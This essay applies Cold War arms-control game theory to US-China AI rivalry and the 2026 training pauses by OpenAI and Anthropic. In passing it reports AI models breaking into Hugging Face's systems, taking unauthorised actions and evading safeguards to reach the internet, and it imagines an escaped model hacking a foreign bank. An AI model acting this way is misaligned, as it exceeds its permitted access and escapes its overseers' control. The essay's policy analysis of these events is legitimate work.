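From the mid-1960s, a superpower that fell behind in missiles could still destroy its rival. China and the United States have the same protection against each other's AI for as long as their nuclear forces can survive an attack. Even a small chance of losing that protection would make restraint much riskier. Suppose each side values mutual restraint at 4, a lone lead at 3, a race at 2 and falling behind at 1, but a lead that disabled the loser's deterrent would be worth 10 to the winner and −50 to the loser. With a 5 per cent chance of such an outcome from a lone lead, each side would need to be about 85 per cent sure of the other's restraint for its own restraint to be worthwhile, up from 50 per cent. Above about a 14 per cent chance, a lone lead would be worth more on average than mutual restraint, and the stag hunt would become a prisoner's dilemma.

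Cheating on a missile treaty usually took years to produce an advantage, so Washington could be patient about the Krasnoyarsk radar. An AI agreement would leave much less time to respond. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as putting the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months. A secret programme that ran for half a year could use up most of that lead. The data centres are probably too large to hide, but a photograph of one does not show what its chips are training, just as a photograph of a silo did not show how many warheads were inside. AI is therefore harder to limit than launchers were, and more like MIRVs, which SALT I did not restrict.

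Signing a missile treaty meant giving up some missiles, but signing a treaty on frontier AI would also mean giving up useful products. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but still argues for slowing down. It now looks doubtful that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the wider economy, as Katzke and Futerman expected. They think verification has worked in the past under those conditions. But the companies pursuing superintelligence sell their models to the public, and armed forces can repurpose the same technology, as Capri (2026) notes in *Who will save the world from a US-China AI arms race?*. In the earlier example of the Soviet arms factories, a large enough benefit from production turned a stag hunt into deadlock. AI companies also have a strong motive to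 keep producing, since Anthropic alone took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter of 2026.

A new missile rarely endangered the country that built it, except by alarming the other side. AI developers have had more direct warnings of danger from their own systems. In July 2026 OpenAI models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during an internal test, and Anthropic disclosed that its own models had taken unauthorised actions. Such incidents give a developer a selfish reason to slow down. But a developer that thinks care is enough to prevent disaster will keep racing, though carefully. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, believes the right choices can make the risks very small, and rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains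 that Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. If Amodei is right, the danger may be too small to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

The last difference is that governments ordered the missiles, but companies now choose which AI models to train, while governments control exports, laws and armies. Each extra player makes trust harder, as happened with China's nuclear build-up.

Unlike Washington and Moscow, American companies have a government above them that could punish cheating. More than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build a way to slow development if necessary. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). OpenAI has since asked Congress for mandatory national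 rules. The companies' motives may be mixed, because strict rules are easiest for well-funded firms to meet. The United States and China have no comparable authority above them.

### Washington and Beijing

In May 2026 President Trump and President Xi met in Beijing and agreed to seek "strategic stability". When the United States and the Soviet Union used that phrase in a joint statement in 1990, they meant removing the incentives for a nuclear first strike. Liu, a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts of the Beijing summit and found that Washington used the phrase to promote deals, while Beijing used it to promote a doctrine.

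AI talks followed in September. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Days later Trump and Xi agreed to a regular AI dialogue and "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" (Xinhua, *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings*, 2026). Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what notice each side would give.

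The channel restrains neither side and requires almost no sacrifice, so it is neither conditional cooperation nor a costly signal. But it could prevent the kind of misunderstanding that Acemoglu and Wolitzky modelled. If an American AI model escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing might take it for an attack by the US government. A quick call could correct the mistake if Beijing believed the caller.

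Amodei had proposed a longer sequence to the UN Security Council that week. He wanted to begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify them, and finally set up a global alert system. Jervis recommended small steps for similar reasons. The two governments began with the alerts, which require the least restraint.

Trump was also rejecting limits in public. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and said China felt the same. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts this with Bessent's diplomacy and with Xi's statement later that day that AI must always remain under human control. Xi gave up little by taking this position, and it suited his government, which wanted Washington to loosen chip export controls.

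The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, and that this had "nothing to do with competition". Voice of America reported that the agreement did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) observes that neither side has explained how it would work. The leaders still differed on wider regulation. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that Trump warned regulation could hamper innovation.

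**For military AI**, the Shenzhen understanding is weak evidence for any reading. Neither leader is likely to want software to start a war without him, so each would probably keep this promise whatever the other did. The understanding also leaves out the systems both countries are building in quantity, such as drone swarms, unless their use counts as a "major" action. Capri calls military AI a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that each country speeds up to avoid becoming the other's victim. But a country with stag-hunt preferences would also speed up if it distrusted its rival, so the race in autonomous weapons could be either game.

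On the push towards superintelligence, Washington's public position is closest to deadlock. Trump has said that the main thing is to beat China, and in the week of the Shenzhen talks the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. This verdict is tentative, because a government with prisoner's dilemma preferences would also seek a lead. Neither government seems to have offered the other a verified slowdown, so nobody has seen either refuse one. Trump also said after Shenzhen that some "joint guardrails" were needed, though he gave no details.

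The dispute over chips looks more like a spiral. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which he says are already being used in cyberattacks. According to Asia Times, Chinese commentators expected tighter controls, which they thought would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency. They also took Washington's interest in AI talks as a sign that it feared losing the race. Bessent says China has ordered few of the chips it is still allowed to buy because it is developing its own. Each side thus treats its own measures as protection and the other's as a threat. The fit is only moderate, because China may have wanted its own chip industry in any case.

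The way the talks are organized may make this worse. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, trade negotiators now coordinate most AI issues, and the dialogue is likely to concentrate on export controls and the governance of models. Chips would then be both a subject of the talks and a source of leverage in them, and a dispute over tariffs could delay work on safety.

### Who paused, and did anyone follow?

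OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers, announced four delays between August and November. The details below come from The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, Nolan, and Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* gives the dates of the September pause.

| When | Company | What it delayed | What prompted it |
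|---|---|---|---|
| Announced 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) on its newest models, for two weeks; its largest run stayed on hold | The Hugging Face breach and a coming model's hacking ability |
| Disclosed around 1 September | Anthropic | Training of unreleased models, for several weeks | Two incidents reported in July |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model evaded safeguards and reached the internet |
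| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model, for at least six weeks | No incident; a higher standard for security and alignment |

Anthropic's pause probably began before OpenAI announced its own in August, since it had already lasted "several weeks" when Anthropic disclosed it about two weeks after OpenAI's announcement. It looked like a response to OpenAI because Anthropic had said just four days before that announcement that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports. The simpler explanation is that both companies were reacting to their own accidents.

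It is also hard to infer a company's aims from a pause. *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026) reports complaints from Chinese internet users that outsiders could not check OpenAI's safety work or distinguish a safety pause from a training run that had gone badly. OpenAI had other reasons to go slowly. In September it was so short of computing power that it stopped taking new subscribers for its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). Both companies were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and a reputation for caution might help them do so.

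Anthropic's November delay is stronger evidence that the company values restraint because no incident preceded it. Suppose an observer thinks a company is equally likely to value restraint or to want only to win, and expects a company that values restraint to pause 80 per cent of the time. If half of the companies that only want to win would also pause after an embarrassing breach, a pause raises the observer's estimate that the company values restraint from 50 to 62 per cent. If only a fifth of them would pause without a breach, the estimate rises to 80 per cent. The delay was also a real sacrifice, since it lasted six weeks and, by Amodei's account, American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

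Ongoing costs may be better signals than short pauses. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers, and Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security. Anthropic also plans to wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones. The wait is short, but rivals can plan around a standing rule more easily than an occasional pause.

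OpenAI did not clearly reciprocate in November. On the day Amodei announced the delay, OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed shared safety standards and limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. They were proposing joint restraint rather than matching the delay. At a staff meeting in September, Altman had raised the idea of coordinating a pause with rival companies. Such an agreement would be full conditional cooperation, with each company slowing down because the others did.

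Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Because the companies are acting together, none of them takes on the burden alone, and auditors could eventually give each company some assurance about the others. But the commitments are voluntary and don't limit the pace of development. So far the Accord is an undemanding form of coordination that could support conditional cooperation later.

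Anthropic had moved the other way in February, when it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy organisation, criticised the decision in a November statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The decision weakened Anthropic's signal of restraint, because a company gives up more by promising to stop regardless of what rivals do than by making a promise with an exit. It does not reveal Anthropic's preferences, because a company in a stag hunt would also avoid promising to be the only one to stop. OpenAI did not obviously race harder in response, and Anthropic later paused twice without a binding promise.

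The short pauses therefore fit none of the standard readings very well. Both companies held back without any assurance that their rivals would, which suggests that they found a few weeks of extra care worthwhile whatever their rivals did. A slowdown of a year or more would be a harder test. The companies' calls for binding rules suggest that they prefer joint restraint to an unrestrained race, which is evidence against deadlock. These calls don't show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma, since a company that would cheat if it could may still welcome a rule that stops everyone from cheating. The stag hunt seems slightly more likely after November, but a single six-week delay is weak evidence.

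### Could American restraint reassure Beijing?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious, and then try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. Lifland thinks a domestic slowdown cannot be enough, because making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. This plan is close to the time-limited initiative that Plous recommended to the superpowers.

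Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thinks companies can build it safely. He does want to slow down, so he seems to prefer that both sides race more slowly, but not that both sides stop. American leaders in the 1970s likewise welcomed limits on the number of missiles while resisting limits on their quality. He and Lifland disagree partly about whether China is willing to respond, but mostly about how long safety work will take. If it takes a few months, the United States can use up some of its lead and needs no treaty, but if it takes a decade, only an agreement with Beijing could provide the time.

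The companies' pauses so far are poor signals to Beijing because they concern rivalry within the United States and internal security, and the US government tightened its chip controls during them. A Chinese official could reasonably conclude that Anthropic had become more careful but the US government had not.

### The case against the analogy

Comparing AI to nuclear arms may mislead because it treats AI as a weapon. A country benefits from a missile by owning it, but it benefits from a general technology mostly by spreading it through its economy. Katzke and Futerman accept that rivals can keep up if AI spreads as gradually as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did. In that case, there would be no point at which one country had won the race, and no single thing for a treaty to ban. Talk of a race could then do harm by making useful trade look like giving in to a rival.

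The Cold War roles fit the Hugging Face breach badly. Clement Delangue, the company's chief executive, told the Security Council that his staff had tried to defend themselves with closed American models, but the models' safeguards blocked them. They fought the attack with an openly available model from China. The attacker was an American company's system, and neither the American nor the Chinese government had ordered anything. A two-by-two payoff table cannot represent a weapon that acts against its owner's wishes, or a rival's product that makes one safer.

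Governments also knew what a nuclear weapon did, even though they disagreed about how many they needed and what the other side intended. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and governments that disagree about whether one will ever exist, or whether it would obey its owner, may not be playing the same game. Better information about each other's intentions would not settle that disagreement.

These are strong objections to applying the superpowers' payoffs to AI or copying their treaties, but weaker objections to asking the same questions about retaliation, detection and trust. AI might also stop spreading gradually if systems began to improve themselves very quickly, and the first developer's lead could then matter as much as the weapons analogy assumes. The analogy already fits autonomous drones better than chatbots, because autonomous drones are weapons. Two armies that build them out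 of fear of each other face much the same problem as the superpowers did with missiles.
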